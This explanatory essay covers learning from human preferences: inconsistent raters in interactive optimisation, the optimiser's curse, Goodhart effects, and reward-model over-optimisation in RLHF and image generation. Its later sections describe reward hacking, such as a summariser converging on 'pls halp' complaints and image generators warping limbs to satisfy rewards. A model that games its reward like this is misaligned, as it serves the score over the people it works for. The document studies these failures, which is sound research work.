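The robot study suggests another reason for caution about the summariser. Ou and colleagues measured ratings of every summary the optimiser showed, including its experiments. If the optimiser was testing unusual settings in the later rounds, average ratings might have stayed low even after it had found an excellent summary.

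### What would be better evidence?

A rise in learned utility is weak evidence of success, because it can occur even when the user has no real preference. In the worked example with three drug-trial summaries, the reader's first choice, between two of them, raised the winner's learned utility from 0 to 0.37. Either summary would have risen to 0.37 if chosen, so a reader who decided by tossing a coin would have produced the same rise.

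Colley and colleagues tracked their optimiser on the first day with a different score, which measures how good the best trade-offs found so far are across all the ratings. Because only the best count, another trial can raise the score or leave it unchanged but can never lower it, so it will tend to rise even if the optimiser picks designs at random. The curve can show that the search has settled, which is one meaning of convergence, but it is little evidence of whether people like the designs it settled on.

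They also found that people's final designs still differed, and took this as a sign that the optimiser had personalised them. It may have, but optimisers that receive random ratings will also produce different designs.

A blind comparison would be more informative. After finishing, the reader could choose between their final summary and one made with the model's default settings, shown in random order and without labels. Familiarity with the task and any change in how strictly the reader judges would then affect both summaries equally.

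A third summary, made with settings that another reader had tuned, would test for personalisation. If people prefer their own summary to the default but like the other reader's just as much, the tuned settings suit people in general. The tuning would still be useful, but a designer could do it once and other people could skip the 20 rounds.

Such a test needs a fair number of people. If 20 out of 30 readers preferred their tuned summary, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 10% of the time even when readers had no real preference. With 40 out of 60, it would occur between 1% and 2% of the time.

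The effort is worthwhile, as Suh and colleagues found when people showed no clear preference for a chatbot whose scores had risen in training.

A blind comparison still can't catch what the reader overlooks, so if the aim was to keep the article's meaning, someone also has to check the summary against the article.

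## Why do some loops never reach a result the user accepts?

Most people in the summary, photo and car studies ended up fairly satisfied. The clearest exception involved a tool for 3D artists, described in *The Human in the Infinite Loop* (Ou, Buschek and colleagues, 2022). When two artists used it in their daily work, only 16 of 134 optimised sessions ended with a model they accepted. Ou and colleagues attribute much of the failure to inconsistent human judgment. Their data show that people were sometimes inconsistent, but not that inconsistency caused the sessions to fail.

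### Two artists and twenty volunteers

A 3D model consists of flat polygons, sometimes millions. Artists remove polygons so that a computer can draw the model faster, but removing too many, or the wrong ones, damages its appearance. Removing polygons by hand can take days or weeks for a complex model.

The tool had nine settings for the removal process. In each round it produced four simplified versions, and the artist rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or 0 for faulty geometry. The tool turned the four ratings into six comparisons, which a Bayesian optimiser used to choose settings for the next round.

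Two professional artists started 549 sessions with it over three months. They stopped 415 of these after the first four versions, without asking for any optimisation. The other 134 sessions lasted 4.1 rounds on average, and 16 of them (11.9%) ended satisfactorily.

Ou and colleagues don't report how many of the 415 short sessions ended because the artist already had a good model. The tool's overall success rate could therefore be anywhere from 3%, if none did, to 79%, if all did. The 134 optimised sessions may also have been the hard cases, if artists accepted the first batch for easier models.

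In a follow-up lab study, 20 people, 16 of them with no 3D experience, simplified five fairly basic models, such as a teapot and a cow. They simplified each model twice, once with the polygon edges visible and once without, in sessions of up to 11 rounds. Of the 200 sessions, 97 (48.5%) ended satisfactorily.

Few of the failed sessions came close to being endless. In the lab, 121 sessions ended within three rounds, but only 97 sessions of any length succeeded, so at least 24 of the short sessions ended without a satisfactory result.

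### Did the ratings rise?

In a successful session, ratings should start low and scattered and end high and close together. Ou and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 79 lab sessions that lasted at least four rounds. The ratings in 36 sessions tested as stationary, meaning that their average and spread stayed about the same over time. Only four of the other 43 sessions showed a significant rise in the average rating.

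This is weak evidence that the ratings weren't improving, because trends are hard to detect in short sessions. The trend test counts how many pairs of rounds are in rising order. In a four-round session, even ratings that rise every round don't pass the usual two-sided test, because one in 12 random orders is an unbroken rise or fall. In an eight-round session, at least 23 of the 28 pairs must be in rising order to pass. Short sessions are also a problem for the stationarity test, which treats ratings as non-stationary until there is enough evidence against that, so some of the 43 sessions may have been too short to classify.

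Ratings can also stay flat while the models improve, if people get stricter as they see better ones. Ou and colleagues therefore checked the optimiser's estimate of the best share of polygons to remove. This estimate rose significantly in three sessions and fell in six. But people had to balance fewer polygons against a better appearance, so a lower estimate could also be progress.

### Identical models with different ratings

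The interviews with the artists provide more direct evidence of inconsistency. In one round, an artist rated four versions of a head 5, 3, 4 and 1, although the last two were identical. He therefore ranked the second version below one of the identical heads and above the other. No utility function over the heads themselves can fit those ratings. But the optimiser's utility function is over settings, so it could fit them by treating one group of settings that produces the head as much better than another.

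The artist said that his ratings depended on what he had seen before, and that he tended to call one version terrible in every round. With this habit, one version gets a bad rating even when all four are good.

Ou and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the influence of earlier experience on later judgments. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) had warned that early experiences can dominate a rating scale, and recommended comparisons instead of ratings. Comparisons within a round cancel out a general rise in strictness, but they don't help with an artist who always picks a loser.

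Other studies also found that order affects scores, though not always in the same way. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 people scored five items, covering all 120 possible orders. The two weakest items got lower scores when they came later, and the best item got somewhat higher ones, perhaps because people avoid extreme scores until they know what the other items are like. In *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012), ratings tended to be high after high ratings and low after low ones. Ou and colleagues suggest the reverse happened with their artists, who may have become more critical after seeing good versions.

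So a designer can't predict from the term "anchoring" which way a rating will move. Any of these effects is a problem for an optimiser that assigns each output one fixed utility, because users score the same output differently depending on what came before it.

### A goal that changes midway

The artist who rated the heads also said he sometimes stopped giving higher scores because he "had decided on a different objective", such as keeping more visual quality and removing fewer polygons.

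Suppose an artist at first wants to remove 80% of the polygons, then decides that appearance matters more and that 50% would be best. Under each goal, the rating is 5 − (d/15)², where d is the distance from the ideal in percentage points:

| Polygons removed | Rating under the old goal | Rating under the new goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 65% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 3 |

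If an optimiser assumes one fixed utility and has the same number of ratings from each goal, spread evenly over the range, it will fit the average. It will settle on 65%, which isn't the best choice under either goal.

If a share w of the ratings comes from the old goal, the average rating peaks at 50 + 30w. After six rounds with the old goal and two with the new one, the optimiser suggests removing 72.5%, which the artist would now rate 2.75. It needs 30 rounds with the new goal to get within five points of the new ideal, and the longest session in the field study lasted 23 rounds. An optimiser that learns from comparisons won't average the two goals so exactly, but the old answers will still slow its shift to the new goal.

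*PREFER* (2026) demonstrates this lag in a program that summarises reviews. A simulated user's interest gradually shifted from one aspect of the reviews to another, and the program's learned preference was slow to follow. A version that selected material partly at random recovered better than one that didn't. An optimiser has fewer chances to detect a change in what people like if it keeps showing them material that fits their old preferences.

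Changing goals can be sensible. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine developers who graded a language model's outputs by their own criteria. The task was to extract named things from text, and two developers at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of them also twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Such consistency makes the feedback easier to fit but less accurate. The study suggests that such criteria may never settle, because they depend on which outputs people see.

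### Losses, small improvements and missed faults

Ou and colleagues also suggest loss aversion as an explanation, the tendency to mind a loss more than we value an equal gain. An artist who has seen a good version may stick with it and reject new versions, even better ones. The utility of a version would then depend on what the artist feared losing, and would change during the session.

There is little evidence of loss aversion in these loops. One artist said it was frustrating to see flawed versions after a partly good one, but anyone might be annoyed when results get worse, as they sometimes will when the optimiser experiments. Researchers could test for loss aversion by having people rate the same version before and after seeing a good one.

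Another proposal is that people become less sensitive to improvements after seeing several good versions, though even someone with a stable utility will seem erratic once the options are nearly equal. In the probit model, with √2 σ set to 1, a utility gap of 0.1 gives the better option only a 54% chance of being chosen. An optimiser would need about 600 comparisons to distinguish that reliably from a coin toss. The usual assumptions fail only if people's judgments get noisier for the same gap, or if they no longer have any preference. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) allows for some of this by modelling the probability that a person can't tell two options apart.

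Users also miss faults. An artist gave four versions of a wheel the top rating without noticing that one had faulty geometry on the back, which the tool's front view hid. Averaging over more rounds wouldn't correct this error, because the same view would hide the fault each time and the optimiser would learn a utility for only the front of the wheel. An oversight like this can also end a session too early, with the artist accepting a broken model.

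Ou uses the wheel to illustrate loss aversion, falling sensitivity, reliance on remembered examples and the influence of the camera angle. This one case fits all four explanations, so we can't use it to decide which is right. The artist said he missed the fault, which is enough to explain his rating.

### Was the tool good enough?

Ou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what caused the failures. They still think human error probably came first, because the optimiser began every session with the same assumptions. But a tool that couldn't produce an acceptable model would also begin every session the same way, and would fail no matter how consistent the artist was.

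The tool may be one cause. Ou and colleagues note that automatic methods often produce unusable results for large models and awkward shapes. The success rate was about four times higher in the lab, where the models were simpler, although most of the people there were also less experienced and perhaps easier to please. In their 2023 study of expertise, which used a version of the same tool with five settings, Ou and colleagues concluded that the underlying algorithm limits what the loop can achieve.

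The optimiser may also have had too little information. An average session in the field study produced about 16 versions, which is very few for searching nine settings. In *Sampling Humans for Optimizing Preferences in Coloring Artwork*, McCourt and Dewancker (2019) started their search with 2D + 1 samples for D settings. For nine settings, that would be 19 samples before the optimiser chose anything.

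Pyae (2026), in *From Prompts to Worlds*, observed 24 people using Marble, a newer commercial system that builds 3D environments from written descriptions. Pyae also attributes failed attempts at refinement to the tool rather than to the users' limitations, citing features that were hard to find, unclear feedback and long waits. This is also an interpretation, since the study didn't compare Marble with an improved version.

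An experiment could separate these explanations. An expert with plenty of time would adjust the nine settings by hand to find out whether any combination gives an acceptable model. If none does, the tool is at fault. Otherwise, a program could take the artist's place and rate versions consistently by how close they come to the acceptable model. If the optimiser still doesn't reach an acceptable result within a few rounds, the failures can be explained without inconsistent human ratings. Ou and colleagues suggest a similar study, using simulated ratings with controlled amounts of noise.

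The two identical heads are still good evidence of inconsistency, because the quality of the tool can't explain why one got a 4 and the other a 1. But Ou and colleagues chose that case for discussion and don't report how often such contradictions occurred.

### Scores that shift while an agent learns

Broader evidence of shifting judgments comes from people who trained game-playing agents. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reanalysed data from 50 people who had watched agents learn three games and scored them continuously from −1 to 1. Each score was matched to a three-frame clip. Most of the 50 people didn't reliably give similar clips similar scores. In examples from one person, nearly identical clips from different times got very different scores.

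Ji and Chen think people's standards changed during training. People may reward an agent for exploring early on, then later expect it to head for the goal. But people can also have a good reason for a different score that three frames don't show. For example, walking into a corner during a treasure hunt makes sense the first time but not the fifth.

Ji and Chen then tried a training method that allows for changing standards. They compared scores only within five-second windows, instead of having a reward model predict the raw scores. Each window held ten scores, which gave 45 comparisons, and they counted differences below 5% of the scale as ties. They first used feedback from the 15 people with the best results on cognitive tests. In all three games, agents trained on these comparisons did better than agents trained on raw scores. Performance dropped when they removed the windows.

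This result fits the idea that standards shift over minutes but hold steady for a few seconds. It also fits the other explanation, because clips from the same five seconds share most of their recent history.

With feedback from all 50 people, the method did slightly worse than raw scores in one game. Ji and Chen got their best results when the 50 people's reward models voted on which clip was better. In two games, agents trained this way beat agents trained on a reward experts designed. Voting works well when everyone wants the agent to find the treasure, but it can't show what one artist wants after they change their mind.

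### Knowing when to stop

Some sessions fail because people don't know when to end them. McCourt and Dewancker had people colour an abstract image by comparing each new version with their favourite so far, for a fixed number of comparisons. Some people said "I think I'm done" before the limit, while others reached it and said "I want to keep going". These informal comments from early testing show that a fixed limit can be too long for some people and too short for others. People who have to continue after they feel finished may also get tired and answer carelessly.

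Keeping the user's favourite image on screen helps the optimiser, but users asked why it always stayed. They also asked, "What colors are available?" Someone who doesn't know what the tool can produce can't tell whether a decent image is the best they'll get or a much better one is two rounds away. They may give up just before a good result, or keep looking for one the tool can't make.

One person sometimes picked an image they hoped would steer the system towards better images later, instead of the one they liked best. This person may have had a complete and stable preference, but the optimiser would still have learned the wrong utility, because it treated every choice as a sign of what they liked.

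In other loops, people may stop too soon. Most participants in *EasyFashion* (2026), a study of a tool for designing clothes and sewing patterns, accepted a design within a few rounds. According to the study, they may have stopped because the task felt complete, even if the design still had problems. Someone who accepts a jacket on screen may only discover that the sleeves are too tight after cutting the cloth.

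## Why can optimising a learned utility harder make the results worse?

Some of the failed sessions might have ended well with a longer search, but searching longer is also risky. Every learned utility contains errors, so the more outputs an optimiser compares, the more likely it is to pick one that scores well by mistake. Sometimes the user just gains less than the scores suggest. The user can also end up worse off than after a shorter search, which researchers call over-optimisation.

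### The highest score is partly luck

Suppose a program writes 100 summaries of an article, scores them all and shows the reader the one with the highest score. Each summary's score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an error. V and X are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The scores then have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. V and X have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score, which makes the winner's expected true value only about 1.8.

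The errors of all 100 summaries average out to zero, so the scoring wasn't biased. But the winner's score tends to be too high, because a summary is more likely to win if its error raises its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It can also inflate the highest rating among 20 designs that someone likes equally.

The optimiser's curse weakens when the options differ in true value. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that with three equally good options and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score exceeds that option's true value by 0.85 on average. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average excess is 0.54, and the best option scores highest 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

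Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average before believing it. With normal distributions and means of zero, the expected true value is

E[V | U] = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The summariser's Gaussian process already shrinks scores this way, turning a rating of 70 into an estimate of 66. But if every score is equally noisy, shrinking lowers them all in proportion, which makes the forecast more realistic but leaves the same summary ranked first.

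More search still helps in this example:

| Summaries generated | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap between score and value keeps growing, which counts as drift, but nobody would be better off with fewer summaries.

### When a few errors are enormous

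Normal distributions make extreme errors very rare. Now suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has a similar bell shape but far more extreme values. The table gives a summary's expected true value for a given score:

| Score | With normal errors | With Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

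With Cauchy errors, a score of 3 often comes from a fairly good summary with a modest error, but a score of 100 almost certainly comes from a huge error, so it is almost no evidence of the summary's quality. The highest-scoring of 100 summaries typically scores around 46, but its expected true value is about 0.06, compared with 1.8 when the errors are normal.

The Cauchy distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that as x grows, the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no gain at all. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

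One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into this paper, objected to calling it "catastrophic" to end up where you started. Independent errors can't make the outcome worse than that. The reply was that losing everything training had added is a bad outcome for a chatbot developer.

Keeping a chatbot close to its starting point doesn't rule this out. Developers measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained and original models give to each reply. Picking the best of n replies has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for the best of two and 3.6 for the best of 100. Suppose one in a million of the original model's replies scores 1,000 by mistake. A trained model that produces such replies 1% of the time raises the average score by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. The other 99% of its replies needn't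 be any better than before. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

The real reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested probably don't make errors like this. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normally distributed across 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. In a direct search for high-scoring strings, the highest-scoring string reached only 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the chatbot would almost never have written it.

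This makes one danger less likely, but it doesn't show that harder optimisation is safe. The guarantee for light-tailed errors also assumes that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt. The discussion under the blog post describes a case where a more accurate scorer does worse. This scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs but noisy about middling ones. High scores then come mostly from middling outputs that were overrated by chance, so the true value of the top-scoring output stops rising as optimisation gets harder. It would have kept rising if the scorer had been equally noisy about every output.

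### When the errors favour bad outputs

Selection does worse than picking at random only if the reward model's errors favour bad outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it still ranks outputs perfectly.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case with three possible outputs, which can be applied to the drug-trial article. Suppose 49% of a program's summaries are accurate, with an acceptability of 0.9, 49% are vague, at 0.6, and 2% are sensational and call the drug a cure, at 0.4. The learned utility is 60% acceptability and 40% excitement, and excitement is 1 for sensational summaries and 0 for the others. Accurate summaries therefore score 0.54, vague ones 0.36 and sensational ones 0.64.

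In everyday use this learned utility looks sound, because it ranks accurate summaries above vague ones and those two kinds make up 98% of the output. Searching harder exposes the flaw:

| Summaries generated | Chance that a sensational one wins | Average score of winner | Average acceptability of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
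| 100 | 87% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Choosing among four summaries helps, mainly by eliminating the vague ones. Choosing among 20 gives the reader a slightly worse summary than picking one at random, even though the score rises all the way down the table.

Researchers use "regressional Goodhart" for the loss from independent errors and "extremal Goodhart" for a proxy's failure on outputs unlike those it was fitted to. Optimising harder can also make results worse when the proxy omits a quality altogether, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

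*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that true value can rise and then fall as optimisation increases, but can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The pattern depends on which outputs the learned utility overrates.

### Summaries that people stopped liking

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to summarise Reddit posts, with paid labelers comparing the summaries. Optimising the learned utility harder at first improved the summaries, according to human judges, and then made them worse.

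"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" describes an experiment in which several summarisers were trained, with different strengths of optimisation, against an early reward model built from about 47,000 human comparisons. Labellers then compared the results with summaries written by the Reddit users who wrote the original posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the labellers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model favoured summaries that people tended to reject.

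The most heavily optimised summariser, at a KL divergence of 250, wrote nearly the same complaint whatever the post was about. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by several question marks and a plea for help ending "pls halp". Its summary of a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics had the same misspelling and the same plea. The summaries were long and still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

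The length may come from a bias that Stiennon and colleagues measured in a later reward model. They had labelers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit also shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. This is a systematic error, like the taste for excitement in the drug-trial example.

The best final summariser trained on human feedback, at a KL divergence of 14, still beat the human-written summaries about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length. ROUGE, the word-overlap score, was a worse target than any of the reward models, because optimising it stopped improving the summaries sooner and at a much lower level of quality.

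### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring that curve precisely with people would take a huge number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

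With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a starting gold score of zero, two formulas fitted the results:

- Picking the best of n replies: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends downwards. For the best of n, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 replies. Losing the whole gain would take some 200 billion replies. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further, because each step starts from the model the last one produced. But it also uses more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the same distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation.

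Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, then found that it held for up to 60,000. They suggest that lucky errors mostly reduce α, while β mostly reflects the proxy's failures on unfamiliar replies. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

The study measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. The gold model had itself learned from human comparisons, so it may have missed things that people care about. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves don't include any resulting loss.

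### What has changed since 2022

Some developers train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the quality of the replies, as judged by another language model, also rose and then fell with these methods. The second of Gao and colleagues' formulas fitted this pattern well.

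Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of feedback matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the chatbot has a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The reasoning builds on the example of the 100 summaries. In a simplified model, replies have independent, normally distributed values, and M comparisons give the optimiser information about at most 2M replies. The best of 2M normal draws is, on average, no more than √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean, so this is the most the optimiser can gain on average from the data. Moving the chatbot further than the comparisons support only adds a risk of over-optimisation.

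Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons, they recorded the highest gold score reached by picking the best of up to 8,192 replies. In the noise-free test with the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak. A straight line explained only 57%, which is much stronger evidence against faster growth. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

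A more accurate reward model isn't necessarily a safer target. Some recent reward models are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), these did better on fixed test sets than models that gave only a verdict, but usually produced worse results when used to train chatbots. Larger reward models gave better results, even when they were bigger than the chatbot being trained. But some half-trained reward models made better targets than the finished versions. This may be because optimisation tends to produce unusual replies.

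### Pictures that score well and look wrong

Image generators now provide some of the clearest examples, because anyone can see the faults. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called Janus-Pro against several rewards, including HPS, which predicts human preferences between images, and an object detector that checks whether the picture contains what the user asked for.

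Each reward mostly improved its own kind of score. Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated pictures that matched the request less well, and the measurements for that run began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. With the object detector as the reward, the scenes were plain and had the right objects, but scored lower for beauty. Combining the two rewards helped only partly. Under every reward, the generator produced warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and blends such as a human body with a bear's head.

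Hong and colleagues then tested whether the rewards could detect such faults. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people had marked as sound and one marked as defective. HPS scored the sound image higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. Two other rewards scored the defective image higher in most pairs, and the object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Training a generator on these rewards would therefore do little or nothing to prevent extra limbs. A new reward built from about 200 example images scored the sound image higher in 80% of pairs, so the faults weren't hard to detect given suitable examples.

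Other generators fail in different ways. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), heavily optimised models added people nobody had asked for and drifted towards an animated style. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that pasted gigantic captions across pictures to satisfy a reward for rendering text. Problems can also arise without training the generator. *MIRA* (2025) adjusts only the random noise from which the generator starts each picture. Simply maximising a reward this way often gives high-contrast, unnatural images too.

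### Why a reader's own loop is safer

The summariser that one reader tunes also has a flawed learned utility, probably a worse one, since it rests on at most 20 rounds of feedback. But the reader rates every summary the optimiser proposes. Suppose the optimiser predicts a rating of 80 out of 100 for a group of settings, with a standard deviation of 20, when the reader would rate the summaries only 50. Because the prediction is high, the optimiser tries those settings. If the noise in the reader's ratings has a standard deviation of 10, a rating of 50 lowers the estimate to 56, and a second one lowers it to about 53. Estimates for similar settings fall as well. The reader therefore sees one or two bad summaries before the error is mostly corrected.

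So in this loop, searching for high scores both finds overestimates and corrects them. Underestimates can last longer, because the optimiser may never propose the underestimated settings, but they only make the reader miss something good. The reader also sees the final summary before accepting it, and 20 rounds are too few to find many one-in-a-million errors.

Most training for chatbots and image generators lacks this check because, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, having people judge every reply would cost too much. Even in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, which did not train the chatbot, each reward model learned from at most 300,000 comparisons and then scored more than a million replies. An overestimate that nobody checks goes uncorrected, and in reinforcement learning its effect grows. If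 "pls halp" earns a high score once, the model writes it more often and earns the same undeserved score each time.

Developers can restore part of the check by pausing to collect new comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues did this, sending labelers thousands of pairs of summaries from models trained against the early reward model, then using the answers to train the next one. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of the benefit. If developers split a distance d into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and the formula holds afresh at every stage, the total gain is

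k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The fresh comparisons add βd ln k, which offsets some of the damage from unfamiliar replies. They don't change α, so the loss from lucky errors remains. The benefit grows slowly with the number of stages, k, since going from 10 to 100 adds only as much as going from one to 10.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining using a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

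Fresh judgments also can't correct an error that all the judges share, such as overlooking the missing age limit.

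## What happens when clicks and viewing time stand in for preferences?

A reader tuning a summariser judges each summary on purpose. People scrolling through a social media feed mostly tap, linger, share or move on, and the platform uses these actions as feedback. The platform gets far more data this way than it would by asking, with no extra effort from users. But a tap may show only that a headline caught someone's eye, so a platform can get very good at predicting taps while its feed drifts from what users want.

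### From predicted behaviour to a ranking

Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the actions a user will probably take. For each post, a model estimates the probability of each action. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Twitter, now X, was the first major platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* X released newer code in January 2026, PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement in its notes on the code.

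Suppose a news app has two posts about the drug trial. One is an accurate report, and the other is a dramatic video that calls the drug a cure. The app asks a few users whether they want more posts like the one they just saw, and a model predicts how everyone else would answer.

| | Weight | Dramatic video | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 1 | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a like | 5 | 4% | 5% |
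| Chance of a share | 10 | 2% | 1% |
| **Score from engagement** | | **0.70** | **0.55** |
| Chance of answering "yes" | 0.5 | 30% | 70% |
| **Score including the survey** | | **0.85** | **0.90** |

The video ranks first on engagement alone, and the report ranks first only if the survey's weight is above 0.375. The app estimates the probabilities from user data, while its designers choose the weights.

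*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven major platforms. Platforms often want to weight ranking signals in the way that keeps the most users coming back in the long run, but there is no agreed way to find those weights. Experiments have to be large and long, and in past data the effects of posts are hard to separate from differences between the people who saw them.

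### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy can fail them by maximising engagement. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without thinking about whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue, and it also decides whether to open the app at all. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones.

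Three properties of the content determine what happens:

- Value, v, is the average benefit of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- Span, q, is the probability after each item that the reflective self remains interested.
- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self want another.

Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. On average, the reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items. The impulsive self then keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring no benefit but still cost W each. This gives

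items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose a user wants to watch five videos per visit on average (q = 0.8). Each has a value of 2 and costs 1 in lost time. The platform then makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else:

| Moreishness | Videos per visit | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
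| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

As moreishness rises, viewing doubles while the user's benefit falls to nothing. At a moreishness of 0.90, a visit would last 14 videos and leave the user worse off by 4, so the reflective self stops opening the app. Engagement therefore rises steadily and then collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness varies, engagement always peaks at the point where the user gains nothing from visiting.

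Ten videos per visit can also be a good sign. If the platform had raised the span to 0.9 and kept moreishness at zero, the user would also have watched an average of ten videos per visit, with a utility of 10.

Engagement can be a poor guide to utility even when nobody acts on impulse. Suppose a repair tutorial takes ten videos worth 1.2 each, when five videos worth 2 each would have been enough. If the user's time is otherwise worth 1 per video, the longer series gets twice the viewing but gives the user a utility of 2 instead of 5. According to the model, whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span and a lower value. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising utility.

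A platform could estimate moreishness by asking people how many videos they want to watch. Someone who wants five videos and watches eight has watched three too many, which implies a moreishness of 0.75. But minimising this excess would be a poor goal, because people who never open the app have no excess, and moreish videos may also be more enjoyable.

The model assumes that users can accurately predict how much they'll gain from a visit, that their tastes stay fixed, and that their reflective self is always right. Someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos and feels guilty afterwards may be wrong to feel guilty, but the model can't represent that possibility.

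### What Twitter users said about their feeds

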